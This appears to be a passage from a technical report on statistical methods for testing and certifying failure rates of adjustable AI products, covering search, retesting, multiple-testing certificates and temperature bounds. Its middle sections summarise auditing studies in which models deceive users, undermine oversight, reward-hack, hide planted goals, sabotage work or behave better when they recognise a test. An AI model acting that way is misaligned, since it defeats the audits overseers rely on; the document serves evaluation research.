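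Random sampling still did best in the early rounds on the most winding boundary tested. Some of the guided methods missed stretches of boundary because they kept measuring near the parts they had already found. These experiments had no measurement noise. A classifier also needs at least one failing setting before it can separate the failing settings from the rest.

### The four-dial assistant, with and without a slope

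In the four-dial assistant as originally defined, the failing region has an abrupt boundary. Until the evaluator measures a setting inside it, every measured rate is 1% plus noise, so the results don't show which direction leads towards the region. Because the predicted rate is the same everywhere, the upper confidence bound is highest at settings far from those already measured. The search therefore spreads its measurements evenly and needs about as many settings as random sampling, roughly 24,000 for a 95% chance of finding the region.

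Now suppose that failures rise gradually. The failing region and its 20% rate stay the same, but with the dangerous prompt the rate outside the region is

R = 1% + (4/3)% × (c_α + c_w + c_T)

where each c is 1 when its dial is in a dangerous position and falls in a straight line to 0 at the farthest position. The rate outside the region therefore stays below 5%, and the share of settings above tolerance is still one in 8,000. The evaluator can search one dial at a time:

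- For each of the 20 prompts, send 1,000 requests with the other dials at random. The dangerous prompt produces about 34 failures and the others about 10 each.
- Keep that prompt and send 2,000 requests at each end of α. The failure rate is about 4.2% at α = 2 and 2.6% at α = −2.
- Keep α = 2 and send 1,000 requests at each end of T. The rate is about 6.0% at T = 1 and 3.1% at T = 0.
- Keep T = 1 and send 100 requests at each of ten values of w, from 0.05 to 0.95. About 20 fail at w = 0.45, and no more than about 5 at any other.

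This takes 27,000 requests and succeeds about 99% of the time. The two-stage random sample needs about 400,000 requests for a 95% chance of success. The search is easier because α and T are most dangerous at one end of their dials. A peak in the middle would take more positions and more requests to find.

On the original assistant, the same search would do worse than random sampling. The dangerous prompt averages only 1.05% there, so it rarely stands out in the first step, and the evaluator usually uses the remaining requests on a harmless prompt. The search finds the region about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% if the evaluator used the 27,000 requests on the two-stage random sample.

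An evaluator can sometimes guide the search by measuring something that changes more gradually than the number of failures. For example, the probability of a token that begins an unacceptable answer may rise well before such answers appear in a sample. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about searching for very rare behaviours, researchers from the laboratory Transluce describe a related technique. They use responses from a second model to calculate a lower bound on how likely the behaviour is, which gives the search a smoother signal than waiting for the behaviour to occur.

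### Agents that write system prompts and scenarios

Developers use another language model to search over free text. Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. The evaluator writes a short seed instruction on what to investigate. An auditor model then writes a system prompt for the target model, sends the target messages and simulates the results of any tools it calls. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation or restart with a new system prompt. A judge model scores the transcripts.

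Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The auditor elicited several kinds of misconduct, including deceiving users, undermining oversight and helping with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 instructions and used two auditor models, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Grok 4 deceived users more often than the other models did. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely deceived users or cooperated with misuse.

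All these targets ran with their default sampling parameters, and Anthropic turned reasoning off by default for its own models and OpenAI's. The auditor therefore varied the system prompts and conversations widely but hardly varied the other dials. For the four-dial assistant, the evaluator would have to let the auditor also change α, w and T, or repeat the audit at several values of each.

If a product allows only approved system prompts, an auditor that writes its own will explore settings outside the permitted range. Dish, a later add-on to Petri, lets evaluators test a model with its real system prompt and surrounding software. This also makes the tests more realistic, so the model is less likely to recognise them and behave better than it would with users. In Petri 2.0, more realistic scenarios and a filter on the auditor's messages together reduced signs of test awareness in Claude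 models by a median of 47%.

An auditor's findings depend heavily on the material the evaluator gives it. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. They gave some auditors records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

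Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours that Slater and colleagues tested, and each condition had only about 20 audits. Still, an evaluator who ran only the weaker configuration would have concluded that reward hacking was rare. In another part of the study, the provider's safeguards blocked some requests from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the auditors. An evaluator has to record such cases as missing tests, because a blocked auditor finds no failures however the target behaves.

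### Why the worst result needs a retest

Every search picks out the most extreme of many noisy measurements, so chance alone can make a harmless setting look bad. Suppose the evaluator sends 59 requests to each of 2,500 settings, all with a true failure rate of 1%. 59 is a natural choice because zero failures in 59 requests would rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Each setting has only a 0.29% chance of four or more failures, but among 2,500 settings about seven would have that many, giving them measured failure rates of at least 6.8%. Another 46 or so would have exactly three failures, a measured rate of just over 5%.

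The measurement at any one setting is unbiased before the search, but picking out settings because their measured failure rates were high introduces a selection error. The evaluator can correct this by testing those settings again with fresh requests and estimating their failure rates from the new results alone.

For example, the evaluator could send 100 new requests to each of the seven settings and count a setting's failure as confirmed if at least 12 go wrong. A setting with a true failure rate of 5% would reach 12 only 0.4% of the time, so the chance of a false confirmation among the seven is at most 3%. A setting with a true failure rate of 20% would reach it about 99% of the time. The retest takes 700 requests, compared with 147,500 for the original sweep.

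Auditing agents add another kind of selection because they can retry messages. If an agent sends the same message 20 times, a 5% failure rate will produce at least one bad response more often than not. The transcript proves that the response is possible, but not that the failure rate exceeds 5%. To estimate the rate, the evaluator has to send new requests at that setting and count every response.

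Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, built a tool for this second step. They recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how often it occurs across many scenarios, without going back to retry. The scenarios come from a language model rather than from real use, so the measured frequency applies only to those scenarios. The result also depends on which model is the auditor. For one planted trait, growing more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, the difference between models with and without the trait was about 6 points with most auditors but only 1 point with GPT-5.

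Retesting on fresh requests doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. A search for the highest score will favour settings where the judge wrongly marks responses as unacceptable, and the same judge will probably repeat the error in the retest. Gupta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their best judge and human scores on 40 transcripts, which is good but leaves room for errors that a search could find. As with apparent interactions, people should read some of the responses first.

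### What it means when a search finds nothing

As with random draws, one confirmed failing setting is enough to refute the claim that every setting is within tolerance.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Let π be the probability, before the search, that a failing region exists, and let d be the search's power, the probability that it would find such a region. After an unsuccessful search, the probability becomes

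π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π]

An evaluator might begin the 27,000-request search of the four-dial assistant with even odds that a failing region exists. If any such region would have a slope like the one above, d is 99% and an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that one exists to 1%. If its boundary would be abrupt, d is 6% and the probability falls only to 48%. An evaluator who doesn't know d can't say how reassuring an unsuccessful search is. Whatever the value of d, an unsuccessful search doesn't give an upper bound on W.

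One way to measure a search's power is to plant failures and count how many it finds. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested three agents on models in which researchers had planted behaviours through training. One agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many copies. Another held hundreds of conversations to look for anything concerning and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though people had to review its transcripts.

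*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models, each given one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit it. An agent tried to identify the behaviour using different tools, with ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. With access to Petri transcripts, the rate was 30.9%, lower than with chat alone, partly because the agent followed leads from the transcripts and explored less on its own.

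The agent's success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

These averages can make repeated searches look more reliable than they are. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, seven runs would find the behaviour 95% of the time. But the agent with ordinary chat found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and on one type of model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, seven runs would find the bias about 36% of the time. An evaluator should report the chance of detecting each kind of failure separately.

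Planted failures can also expose weaknesses in how people read the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The researcher, working with an automated auditor, classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's summary and average scores identified only one saboteur. The auditor had produced clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts per model obscured it, and the researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their behaviour, so the test provides little evidence about models that do.

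An evaluator can measure the power of a search on an adjustable product by planting failures at certain dial settings. One team writes software that makes the product respond unacceptably whenever the setting falls in a secret region, and a second team runs the search without knowing where the region is. If the second team finds all of 20 regions drawn at random from one class, the power for that class is at least 86% with 95% confidence, because a search with 86% power would find all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The regions should vary in size, in the number of dials involved and in how steeply failures rise around them, and the evaluator should report a separate result for each class.

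Anthropic warns that planted failures may not be representative of those in real models. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training to insert a behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged by itself. A high score on planted failures is therefore evidence about the classes of failure tested, while a low score is a good reason to distrust a search that finds nothing.

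### Worst cases that nobody uses

A developer may object that no customer would choose the worst setting. This criticism can be fair, because a search looks for the highest failure rate. Anthropic acknowledges that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out a behaviour, and that the mix of scenarios is largely arbitrary. A high score therefore doesn't mean that users will often encounter the behaviour.

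To reduce total harm, the evaluator can search for the setting with the highest q(λ)R(λ), where q(λ) is the share of requests sent at that setting. Suppose one setting fails 20% of the time but receives 0.01% of requests, while another fails 3% of the time and receives 30%. Out of a million requests, the first produces 20 bad responses and the second 9,000. This search would select the second setting, even though its failure rate is within a 5% tolerance.

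But the way people use a product can change after release, and some users look for settings that produce forbidden content. If the developer claims the product is within tolerance at every setting, a failing setting makes that claim false even if nobody uses it.

When a setting really has no users, the developer can remove it with little loss, for example by lowering a dial's maximum or withdrawing a system prompt. For the four-dial assistant, capping α at 1.5 would remove the failing region and an eighth of α's range. The evaluator then has to search the remaining settings, because the next-worst one may also exceed the tolerance.

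## Statistical certificates for a list of settings

A search that finds no failing setting puts no upper limit on the worst failure rate. An evaluator can get one by listing settings and testing a separate claim about each. The evaluator might then certify, with 95% confidence, that every setting that passed has a failure rate of at most 5%.

### Certifying one setting

For a single setting, the evaluator draws n requests independently from the stated distribution, sends each one once and counts the unacceptable responses, k. The usual upper bound on the failure rate R is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the rate U that solves

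P(Bin(n, U) ≤ k) = δ

where Bin(n, U) is the number of failures among n requests when each fails with probability U, and δ is the chance of error that the evaluator accepts. With δ = 5%, the bound is too low in at most 5% of experiments, whatever the true rate. If k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, and 59 is the smallest n that brings U below 5%.

Requiring a clean run rejects many good settings. One that fails on 1% of requests gets through 59 without a failure only 55% of the time. Allowing a few failures makes it more likely to pass, at the price of more requests:

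| Failures allowed | Requests needed to certify 5% | Chance that a setting with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing. An evaluator who plans on 59 requests, sees one failure and continues to 93 gives the setting two chances to pass. A setting that fails just over 5% of the time would then get a certificate about 7.5% of the time.

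### Why errors accumulate over many settings

Suppose we test 20 settings with 59 requests each, and every setting fails slightly more than 5% of the time. Each setting has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 59. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one setting is wrongly certified. Each certificate is valid by itself at 95% confidence, but the claim that every certified setting is within tolerance is more likely to be false than true.

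This wouldn't happen with the four-dial assistant, because the only grid setting above tolerance fails on 20% of requests and has about a two in a million chance of giving 59 acceptable responses in a row. But the evaluator doesn't know in advance how far above tolerance the failing settings are, so the certificate has to hold even if many of them are only just above it.

### The Learn then Test procedure

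Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, gave a general solution. They were choosing thresholds for prediction systems, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object, but the method works for any adjustable parameter. Applied to dials, it has four steps:

1. Fix the list of settings λ₁, …, λ_N, the tolerance ε and the error level δ.
2. For each setting, state the null hypothesis Hⱼ: R(λⱼ) > ε. In other words, assume that the setting fails too often until the data contradict it.
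3. Test the setting and compute its p-value, pⱼ = P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ kⱼ), where kⱼ is the number of failures. This is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly ε.
4. Apply a rule that rejects null hypotheses with small p-values and has at most a probability δ of rejecting any true one. Certify the settings whose null hypotheses it rejects.

The p-value pⱼ is valid because, when a setting's failure rate is above tolerance, pⱼ falls below any number u with probability at most u. For 59 requests and no failures, pⱼ is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

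The theorem is that

P(R(λ) ≤ ε for every certified λ) ≥ 1 − δ

The claim can be false only if some certified setting exceeds the tolerance. In that case the rule has rejected a true null hypothesis, which happens with probability at most δ. If no setting passes, the evaluator certifies nothing, and the theorem still holds.

This argument holds however R changes with λ. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind required a single parameter and an error rate that only rose or only fell as that parameter increased. Steering breaks the second condition because harmful responses can become common at a moderate strength and disappear at a higher one. Learn then Test remains valid in this case, and also when several parameters are adjusted at once.

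The method can also limit more than one kind of failure, such as harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests. Each setting then has two p-values, one for each limit, and the evaluator uses the larger one in step 4, so that a setting passes only if it meets both limits. For responses scored from 0 to 1 instead of pass or fail, Angelopoulos and colleagues provide a different p-value, which equals the binomial one when every score is zero.

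### Certifying the whole grid

The simplest rule for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a setting if its p-value is at most δ/N. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the errors' individual chances. There are at most N possible errors, each with a chance of at most δ/N, so the chance of at least one error is at most δ.

The four-dial assistant's grid has 2,500 settings, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/2,500, or 0.002%. The smallest n that satisfies 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.00002 is 211, so the evaluator needs 211 requests without a failure at each setting, or 527,500 responses in total.

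With the correction, certifying 2,500 settings together takes less than four times as many requests per setting as certifying one, and doubling the list adds only about 14 requests per setting. Most of the work comes from having to test every setting.

However, few of the assistant's settings would pass this test. A setting with a 1% failure rate has a 12% chance of giving 211 acceptable responses in a row, so if the 2,499 settings that deserve certification all failed at that rate, the evaluator would certify only about 300 of them. With 600 requests per setting, a setting can fail up to ten times and still pass under the correction, and one with a 1% failure rate passes 96% of the time. Testing every setting this way takes 1.5 million responses.

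Holm's step-down procedure certifies every setting that Bonferroni does, and often more, from the same data. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with δ/N, the second with δ/(N − 1), the third with δ/(N − 2) and so on, certifying settings until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With 600 requests per setting, about 2,400 of the assistant's settings would have ten failures or fewer. After certifying those, the evaluator would compare the rest with a threshold more than 20 times as large, which allows 13 failures, and would end up certifying nearly all the good settings. The setting with the 20% failure rate would have about 120 failures and no realistic chance of passing.

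### Testing in a fixed order

If the evaluator can guess where failures are likely to begin, they can use fixed sequence testing, which needs less data. The evaluator orders the settings from most to least likely to pass and tests each at the full level δ. Testing stops at the first setting that doesn't pass, and no later setting gets a certificate.

No correction is needed, because the evaluator can certify a setting whose true failure rate exceeds the tolerance only if they certify the first such setting in the order. The chance of that is at most δ.

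Steering strength suits this rule because α = 0 is a natural place to start. Suppose there are 41 positions, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with the other dials fixed. One sequence runs upwards from 0 to 2 and the other downwards from −0.1 to −2, each with half of the 5% error level. Each position then needs 72 requests without a failure, because 0.95⁷² is just under 2.5%. With Bonferroni it would need 131. Testing all 41 positions therefore takes 2,952 responses instead of 5,371.

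The evaluator can save a few more requests by testing α = 0 first at the full 5%, which takes 59 requests, and dividing the 5% between the two directions only if that setting passes. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a general form of this idea, called sequential graphical testing. The evaluator gives each setting a share of δ and, whenever a setting passes, transfers its share to neighbouring settings according to a plan made in advance.

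One unlucky result ends a fixed sequence. A position with a 1% failure rate has only a 48% chance of giving 72 acceptable responses in a row, so the evaluator would typically stop after one or two positions in each direction. Testing each position with more requests and allowing some failures makes this much less likely. With 400 requests and up to 11 failures allowed at each position, all 41 positions would pass about 96% of the time if each failed on 1% of requests. Bonferroni allows only seven failures in 400, so it would leave out about two of the 41 positions on average.

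With the other three dials in their dangerous positions, the same test would usually certify every strength from −2 to 1.5 and stop at 1.6, the first listed strength in the failing region. It leaves any safe positions beyond a failing one uncertified. In the steering experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, testing in increasing order of α would have stopped by α = 2.5 and left out α = 5, where the text was harmless only because it was incoherent.

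The choice of starting point can decide the result. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied three commercial interfaces that return a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. An application acts on the top answer if its probability meets a threshold and otherwise passes the request to a person. For each of 51 languages, the study searched 50 candidate thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.99, for one at which, with 90% confidence, no more than 5% of the answers acted on would be wrong. Bonferroni required at least 122 answers without an error, while a fixed sequence starting at 0.99 required 45.

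With 500 labelled requests per language, the fixed sequence certified a threshold in 87% of trials on Microsoft's interface, compared with 23% for Bonferroni. When Yao and colleagues started the sequence at 1.00 instead of 0.99, it certified a threshold in none of the trials. Microsoft's interface never returned a probability of exactly 1.00, so the first test had no data and the sequence ended there. On OpenAI's interface, the share of successful trials fell from 18% to 10%, and the order of the languages reversed. Starting at 0.99, the application could automatically handle 24% of requests in English and an average of 6% in other languages. Starting at 1.00, it could handle 2% in English and an average of 3% in other languages.

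All these certificates were valid, because the theorem limits false certificates but does not guarantee how many good settings will pass. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat a missing certificate as evidence against a language. The first setting should have plenty of data, and the evaluator should have good reason to expect it to pass. For an adjustable model, this will often be the default setting.

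An evaluator with no good guess about the order in which to test the settings is better off with Bonferroni or Holm. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a Bonferroni correction for a medical question-answering system whose error rate can go up or down as the threshold for answering falls. A compromise is to start fixed sequences at several points, such as 20 evenly spaced ones, and divide δ equally among the sequences.

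### Reusing requests and fixing the list

The evaluator can send the same requests at every setting. This makes the results dependent, since an easy sample of requests will make all the settings look better. But the Bonferroni correction adds up the chances of error, which is valid whether or not the errors are related, and Holm's procedure is also valid under any dependence. The argument for a fixed sequence involves only the first bad setting, so dependence doesn't affect it either. False certificates may come in clusters, but the chance of issuing any is still at most δ.

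For the assistant's grid, the evaluator therefore needs 211 different requests instead of 527,500. That saves a lot of work if experts have to write the requests, although the model still has to respond to each one at all 2,500 settings. The requests within a setting must be independent draws, so the evaluator can't send ten requests 21 times each instead.

The list, by contrast, has to be final before the evaluator sees any results. If all 2,500 settings failed slightly more than 5% of the time, about 120 would still get through 59 requests without a failure. If the evaluator then claimed that the list had consisted of only those 120, every certificate would be false. Reordering a fixed sequence to put the best results first causes the same kind of error, as does rerunning a failed test until it passes. The evaluator also can't change the tolerance or the grading rules after seeing results.

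The evaluator can use a separate sample to draw up the list or choose the order, but the final test then needs fresh requests, as it does when retesting the worst settings from a search. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, did this for a system that samples responses from a language model until it has a set that probably includes an acceptable one. The system has three thresholds, and their combinations have no obvious order, so they used part of their data to find promising combinations, then tested those in a fixed sequence on the rest.

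After certification, a developer can look at the same results again and pick whichever certified setting is most helpful or cheapest, because the theorem covers all the certified settings together. Quach and colleagues picked the combination that produced the smallest sets and wasted the fewest samples.

### Choosing among prompts and configurations

This freedom to choose afterwards makes the method useful for system prompts. In *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023), a developer supplies candidate prompts and gets back a set that, with probability 1 − δ, all meet a chosen limit. In the worked example, a company has five possible instructions and five possible sample conversations, which make 25 combinations. It wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses will score below 0.05 for toxicity. It then deploys the most helpful of the combinations that pass.

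With exact binomial tests and a Bonferroni correction, each of the 25 combinations would need 80 responses, none of them toxic. Zollo and colleagues also bound other quantities, such as the average toxicity of the worst responses and the difference in quality between groups of users.

For the four-dial assistant with w, α and T fixed, certifying all 20 approved prompts takes 117 responses per prompt without a failure, or 2,340 in total. Prompts have no natural order, so to test them in a fixed sequence, the order would have to come from a pilot or from experience with earlier models.

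Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, came closer to certifying a product with several dials. They listed 24 configurations, each combining a saved version of a model with a system prompt and a rule for sampling tokens, and fixed the list before testing. For each configuration, they used 4,000 prompts to propose a minimum score on a scale from 0 to 100, then tested on 2,500 new prompts whether fewer than 10% of responses fell below it. This is the same test as before, with a score below the minimum counting as a failure and a tolerance of 10%. They ran all 24 configurations on the same prompts and used Holm's procedure to decide which minimum scores to certify.

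Over 500 repetitions, the certified minimum for the selected configuration was correct 96.4% of the time, slightly above the 95% that the theory guarantees. This minimum was on average 1.5 points higher than with Bonferroni. In 2.4% of repetitions, the procedure certified no configuration as good enough to deploy. Five language models did the scoring, and Shihab and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers these models' scores, not harm to people.

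An imperfect judge weakens any of these certificates. If it misses half of the unacceptable responses and never flags an acceptable one, certifying a judged rate of at most 5% allows a true rate of up to 10%. An evaluator who knew the judge's error rates could test against 2.5% instead, which takes 119 requests without a flagged response at a single setting. In practice, those error rates are also estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) points out that using only a small set of accurately labelled responses is valid but makes it hard to certify a good model. It proposes instead using a larger set labelled by the judge and comparing the judged failure rate with a threshold corrected for the judge's errors.

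### A random setting or every listed setting

Some certificates need far fewer responses because they make a much weaker claim. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, December 2025) is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts and certifying how a model behaves on them. The evaluator represents scenarios as a graph of points joined by lines. In one example, each point is a question that invites a harmful answer and lines join questions with similar meanings, so a random path gives a conversation that moves between related topics. The program draws many such conversations independently, counts the acceptable outcomes and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval.

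The interval's lower end can also show that a model fails too often. Chaudhary and colleagues found, with high confidence, that the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gave unsafe or incorrect responses at least 90% of the time in simulated right turns in the rain. They also found, with 95% confidence, that the small language model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts.

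These results apply to a prompt drawn at random from the stated distribution, so the failure rate on a particular prompt could be much higher or lower. An evaluator could also draw a new setting at random with every request. For the four-dial assistant, 59 acceptable responses would then certify that the average failure rate over the grid is at most 5%. That claim would be correct, because the true average is about 1.01%, but a deployer who used the one bad setting would still see 20% of requests fail.

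The cost depends mainly on how many settings the claim covers individually:

| Claim about the four-dial assistant, at 95% confidence | Responses needed if none fail |
|---|---|
| One named setting is within tolerance | 59 |
| The average over all 2,500 grid settings is within tolerance | 59, each at a random setting |
| Each of 20 prompts is within tolerance, with the other dials fixed | 2,340 |
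| Each of 41 steering strengths is within tolerance, tested outwards from 0 | 2,952 |
| Each of the 2,500 grid settings is within tolerance | 527,500 |

The average is enough to estimate total harm, but to tell deployers that every setting on the list is within tolerance, a company needs to test each one. Even then, the certificate doesn't cover settings between the listed ones.

The same distinction applies to kinds of request. Wang, Wang and Yang certified separate thresholds for questions on which eight sampled answers agreed immediately and for those that took further rounds to settle, because the two groups had different error rates. A single threshold could be right on average but wrong for each group. If an evaluator wanted a separate certificate for each of ten languages at every grid setting of the assistant, the list would grow to 25,000 claims. Each claim would need 256 requests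 without a failure, which makes 6.4 million responses in total.

### When conditions change

All these certificates assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. If a share q of later requests is of a new kind, the failure rate can rise to (1 − q)ε + q, where ε is the certified rate. With a certified rate of 5%, the true rate could rise to 14.5% if one request in ten is of a new kind.

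Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether confidence thresholds chosen on one set of questions still limit errors on another. Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Answers that met a threshold were accepted and the remaining questions went to a person, with the aim of keeping errors among the accepted answers to at most 20%. Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, to the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. All five models tested this way exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

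The largest overshoots came from models that had not been certified on ARC. The two of the five that had been, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, exceeded the limit by 10.8 and 1.3 points. So certification identified the models that did better, but neither certificate held on the new questions. When Shen ran the certification separately on TruthfulQA, only Qwen2.5-14B passed, with a stricter threshold that accepted 44% of its answers, 14.2% of which were wrong.

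Zollo and colleagues extended some of their bounds to cases where test requests and later requests come from different distributions. They also note that their method works on a model behind an API only if nobody changes the model without the developer's knowledge. An unannounced update by the provider could therefore invalidate a certificate even if the deployer changes nothing.

Turning a dial has the same effect on a certificate for another part of the system. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, November 2026) certifies the error rate of safety judges, models that decide whether another model's responses are safe. The developer can train and certify a judge on the same labelled examples because the bound includes a penalty for the length of the computer code that describes what the judge learned. The penalty resembles a Bonferroni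 correction over all the judges that codes of that length could describe. In one case, the researchers cut the description from 576 bits to 80. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, the most compressed judges had certified error rates of 17% to 23%, while judges trained in the standard way had no useful bound.

Each of these certificates covers responses from one fixed source, which Lamb and colleagues define by the model's weights, system prompt and method of sampling tokens, and by the distribution of prompts. If any of these changes, the developer has to recompute the certificate on a labelled sample from the new source. A deployer who raises the temperature therefore can't rely on the old certificate for the safety judge, even though the judge is unchanged. For the four-dial assistant, separate certificates for the judge would require a labelled sample at each of the 2,500 grid settings.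 A single sample drawn from all of them would certify only the judge's average error rate over the grid.

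## Guarantees for settings between the tested ones

Certificates for listed settings don't cover the settings between them. If a deployer can choose any steering strength α between −2 and 2, a list in steps of 0.1 leaves out almost every possible strength. To cover the rest, the evaluator needs a limit on how fast the failure rate R can change as α changes.

Suppose R provably changes by at most L for each unit that a dial moves. If R is at most ε − Lr at a tested position, it is at most ε everywhere within distance r. For example, if the tolerance ε is 5% and L is 10 percentage points per unit, certifying that R is at most 4% at one position guarantees that it is at most 5% within 0.1 on either side. Five such positions are enough to cover a dial that runs from 0 to 1.

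With several dials the changes can add up, so the evaluator has to divide the one-point margin among them. Two such dials need 10 positions each, or 100 settings, and three need 15 each, or 3,375. In general, d dials need (5d)ᵈ settings. If moving any numerical dial of the four-dial assistant across its whole range changed R by at most 10 points, covering all 20 prompts would take 67,500 settings (3,375 for each prompt). With a Bonferroni correction, each setting would need 346 requests without a failure, or about 23 million responses in total.

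The assistant doesn't meet this condition, because its failure rate jumps from 1% to 20% at the edge of the failing region. A grid this fine would happen to include settings inside that region, but a smaller failing region could fit between the tested points, and only a proven value of L can rule that out.

### A proof for temperature

Temperature is the easiest dial to prove something about, because it acts only at the last step and through a known formula. Let β = 1/T. The probability pᵢ of token i is proportional to exp(βzᵢ), where zᵢ is its score. As β changes,

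dpᵢ/dβ = pᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)

where z̄ is the average score, weighted by the current probabilities.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. As β moves, this distance grows at a rate of at most

½ Σ pᵢ|zᵢ − z̄|

The sum is the average distance of the scores from their mean, which can't exceed their standard deviation. If the scores span Δ from lowest to highest, the standard deviation is at most Δ/2. The rate is therefore at most Δ/4, and the distance between the next-token distributions at β and β′ is at most Δ|β − β′|/4.

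In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) proved a more general version that covers any change in the scores. They wanted to know how much a model's behaviour can differ when different software runs the same weights. None of their 7,000 comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B violated the bound.

To extend the bound to a whole response, imagine the model writing the response at both temperatures, with the random choices linked so that the two versions agree as often as possible. At each token they diverge with probability at most Δ|β − β′|/4, so over n tokens the chance that they differ anywhere is at most n times that. Identical responses get the same grade, so

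|R(β) − R(β′)| ≤ nΔ|β − β′|/4

For Δ = 30 and n = 500, the right-hand side is 3,750|β − β′|. Holding the change in R to one percentage point means β can move by only about 0.0000027. Each tested point covers that distance on both sides, so the evaluator needs 187,500 points per unit of β.

One unit of β covers only the temperatures from 0.5 to 1. Certifying all the points in it would take about 70 million responses even if no response failed. As T approaches 0, β grows without limit, so no finite number of these points covers the assistant's whole temperature dial. The proof is sound, but the result is useless for long responses.

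### Where the temperature bound loses

The bound is loose because the span Δ includes tokens that the model has practically no chance of choosing. If two candidate tokens have scores 4 points apart, their probabilities shift at a rate of 0.07 per unit of β at T = 1, while the bound with Δ = 30 allows 7.5. In practice, Wu and Xu measured an average shift that was about 7% of what a slightly looser form of their bound allows, because most of the probability sits on a few of the model's 152,064 tokens.

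Multiplying by n also gives a looser bound than necessary. Wu and Xu also proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most Δ²(β − β′)²/8 per token. Adding this up over the response and applying a standard inequality gives a total variation distance of at most √n Δ|β − β′|/4. With √n in place of n, the evaluator needs about 8,400 points per unit of β instead of 187,500, which still means about 2.5 million responses.

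The remaining loss, which is harder to avoid, arises because the proof treats every change in wording as if it could make an acceptable response unacceptable. Yet two temperatures can produce different wording almost every time and still have the same failure rate. For long responses this is probably the largest loss, and reducing it would require a proof that accounts for what the responses mean.

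For a one-token answer, such as "yes" or "no" from a safety classifier, the evaluator can use the scores from one run to calculate the probability of the wrong answer at every temperature, and so doesn't need the bound.

### Top-p and top-k sampling cause jumps

The bound assumes that probabilities change smoothly with temperature, but top-p sampling makes them jump. In the earlier example with four candidate tokens, the probability of token D jumped from zero to 5% at a temperature of about 1.25. The distributions at two temperatures on either side of that point differ by at least 5% in total variation, however close the temperatures are, so no finite L exists.

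Top-k sampling doesn't cause jumps in token probabilities when only the temperature changes, because the order of the tokens stays the same, but it can cause them when another setting changes the scores. Suppose k = 2 and three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 20.01% and 19.99%. Top-k sampling drops the third token, so the model picks the second about 25% of the time and never picks the third. A tiny increase in steering strength could swap the order of those two tokens, and the third token's probability would jump from zero to about 25%.

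The same thing happens at T = 0, where the model keeps only the top token. Wu and Xu proved that the top token can't change as long as its lead over the runner-up is larger than the span of the changes in the scores. When the lead is small, even a different batch size can change it. Running prompts in batches of 50 instead of one at a time changed the top token on 5 of 500 prompts. In five of the seven software configurations they compared with a high-precision reference, the top token changed only among the 39 prompts where the lead was below 0.25. A certificate for a setting at T = 0 should therefore also name the software that runs the model.

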